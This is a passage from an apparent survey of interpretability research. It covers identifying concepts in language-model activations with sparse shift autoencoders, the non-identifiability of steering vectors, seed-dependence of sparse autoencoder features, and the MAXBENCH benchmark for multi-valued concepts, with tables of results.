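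The limit on non-zero coordinates separates the concepts. Suppose that a third of the pairs differ only in sentiment $s$, a third only in formality $f$, and a third in both. The true concepts need $4/3$ non-zero coordinates per pair on average. A 45-degree rotation needs 2, and the coordinates $(s,\, s+f)$ need $5/3$, so the limit excludes both alternatives.

Now suppose that sentiment changes in every pair and formality in half of them. The true concepts have an average of 1.5 non-zero coordinates per pair, but so do the false coordinates $(s+f,\, f)$. A steering vector for the second false coordinate would raise formality and lower sentiment. To prevent this, Joshi and colleagues require that for each concept, every other concept changes in some pair while that concept stays fixed. This is the same condition as in structural diversity and the filtered datasets. The concepts may be correlated,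 but the sizes of their changes must vary continuously.

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on final-layer activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. The table gives the MCC between learned coordinates and concept labels. GemmaScope is a set of ordinary sparse autoencoders trained on large general datasets.

| Texts | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Linear probe (uses labels) |
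|---|---|---|---|
| Words, language changes | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Words, gender changes | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Words, up to two concepts change | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Words, two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The result for correlated concepts is the best evidence for the method. In the first two rows only one concept changes, so the method has nothing to separate. On the last four, more realistic datasets, its advantage is smaller and labels help much more. The score for biographies also has a standard deviation of 0.21.

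Steering gave more encouraging results. A vector for changing English to French, learned from words for occupations, also worked on words for household objects. Vectors from ordinary sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines. However, good steering is weak evidence that concepts have been identified, because when Joshi and colleagues gave their autoencoder more coordinates than there were changing concepts, steering improved even though the MCC dropped substantially.

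They also suggest pairing any two prompts from a dataset. The theory supports this less, because two unrelated paragraphs may differ in thousands of concepts, which is more than the number of dimensions in the activation.

*Causal Differentiating Concepts*, by Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, compares classes of model behaviour instead. In its example, a language model reads a short biography and judges whether the person earns a six-figure salary. The model is likely to say yes for lawyers and unlikely to for painters, but its answer for accountants depends on gender. This gives four classes, and the two for accountants differ only in gender. The method assumes that, for each concept, there is a pair of classes where moving from one to the other requires changing only that concept. It also assumes that a softmax classifier predicts the class from the concepts. Under these assumptions, each concept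 is identifiable up to order and scale. With two or three simulated concepts, the method reached an MCC of 0.89 to 0.99, compared with 0.60 to 0.86 for versions without the constraint. But in a real model, nobody can check whether each concept has such a pair of classes.

### Different vectors, same behaviour

A steering vector that works may not be the only one that does. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) treats two vectors as observationally equivalent if adding either one gives the same outputs, at any strength and for any prompt. Rescaling a vector makes no real difference, because adjusting the strength compensates for it. A more serious ambiguity comes from directions that the later layers don't carry through to the outputs. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the activation, and $Jv_0 = 0$, then $v$ and $v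 + v_0$ have the same effect to first order.

The number of such directions depends on what one measures. If a researcher tracks only the log odds of "yes" against "no", $J$ has a single row, so with 4,096-dimensional activations, 4,095 independent directions leave the log odds unchanged for a given prompt. Tracking the whole vocabulary over many prompts leaves far fewer, because $J$ changes with the prompt and $v_0$ must leave the outputs unchanged for every one. Strong steering may also reveal differences that the first-order approximation misses.

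The ambiguity in ordinary sparse autoencoders is easier to observe, because training one again with a different random seed produces different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed and found that autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on the same activations from a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. The same problem appeared in three language models and several kinds of autoencoder. TopK autoencoders, a newer design that keeps only a fixed number of the largest features, depended more on the seed than the older design with an L1 penalty, even at equal sparsity. They therefore advise treating the features as a useful decomposition rather than a list of what the model "truly" uses.

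The features that change from run to run matter less than this figure suggests. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in an independent run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict the next token. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or wording. In a simulation with known features, different runs recovered the same low-dimensional subspaces but divided them into individual features differently. One would expect this pattern when a group of concepts is identifiable only as a block.

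Agreement between seeds does not by itself establish what a feature means. In the experiment with Alice's stated opinion, CCS consistently found the wrong thing across seeds. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* penalises the number of outputs each latent affects, which might reduce the dependence on seeds, but its experiments used simulated data and images.

### Concepts with many values

Most of these methods look for one direction per concept, which suits a concept with two values, such as "formal or informal", better than one with many, such as "animals". *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark for concepts with many values, covering animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days of the week and years. It compares ten ways of finding a concept in four language models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

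Each method must describe a region of activation space. The benchmark draws random points from this region, moves the model's activations towards them while the model answers an unrelated request, and has another language model judge the answers. The score is the harmonic mean of four parts, each from 0 to 2: how clearly an answer expresses the concept, how fluent it is, how well it follows the request, and how varied the answers are. For the concept of animals, a method that produces only answers about dogs loses points for variety.

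The comparison included two versions of the difference of means. The first is a single direction, the difference between the average activations for texts about the concept and for other texts. The second takes the differences between classes within the concept, such as Monday and Tuesday, and finds the main directions among them. These directions define an affine subspace, a region centred on the concept's average activation rather than on the origin. With Gemma-3-1B, the smallest model, the single direction scored 1.04 over all six concepts and the affine version scored 1.59. The other affine methods scored almost the same, at least 1.54, and sparse autoencoders scored 0.99.

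Results for days of the week were similar in the other models, except that prompting, which simply asks the model to include the concept, did much better:

| Model | Prompting | Difference of means, one direction | Difference of means, affine | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.86 | 1.12 | 1.81 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 1.80 | 0.55 | 1.71 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.86 | 1.39 | 1.81 | 1.40 |
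| Gemma-3-27B | 1.87 | 1.33 | 1.76 | 1.31 |

Fitting a curve through the seven days reached 1.93 with Gemma-3-27B, slightly better than prompting, but this method works only for concepts with ordered values.

The comparison is probably unfair to single directions. Appapogu and colleagues describe sampling random points symmetrically around the centre of the region. For a single direction, the centre is the origin, so about half of the points would push the model away from the concept, whereas normal steering only pushes towards it. The researchers report that simply adding the direction often made the model repeat a few examples, but they give no scores for this version.

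Scores fell in all four models when Appapogu and colleagues moved the centre of the affine methods to the origin. With Gemma-3-1B, sampling in every direction around the concept's average activation still scored 1.39 without any learned directions. Much of the benefit in that model therefore came from averaging activations from texts about the concept, which involves no comparison between classes. The same method scored considerably lower in the other three models, where the learned directions seem to matter more.
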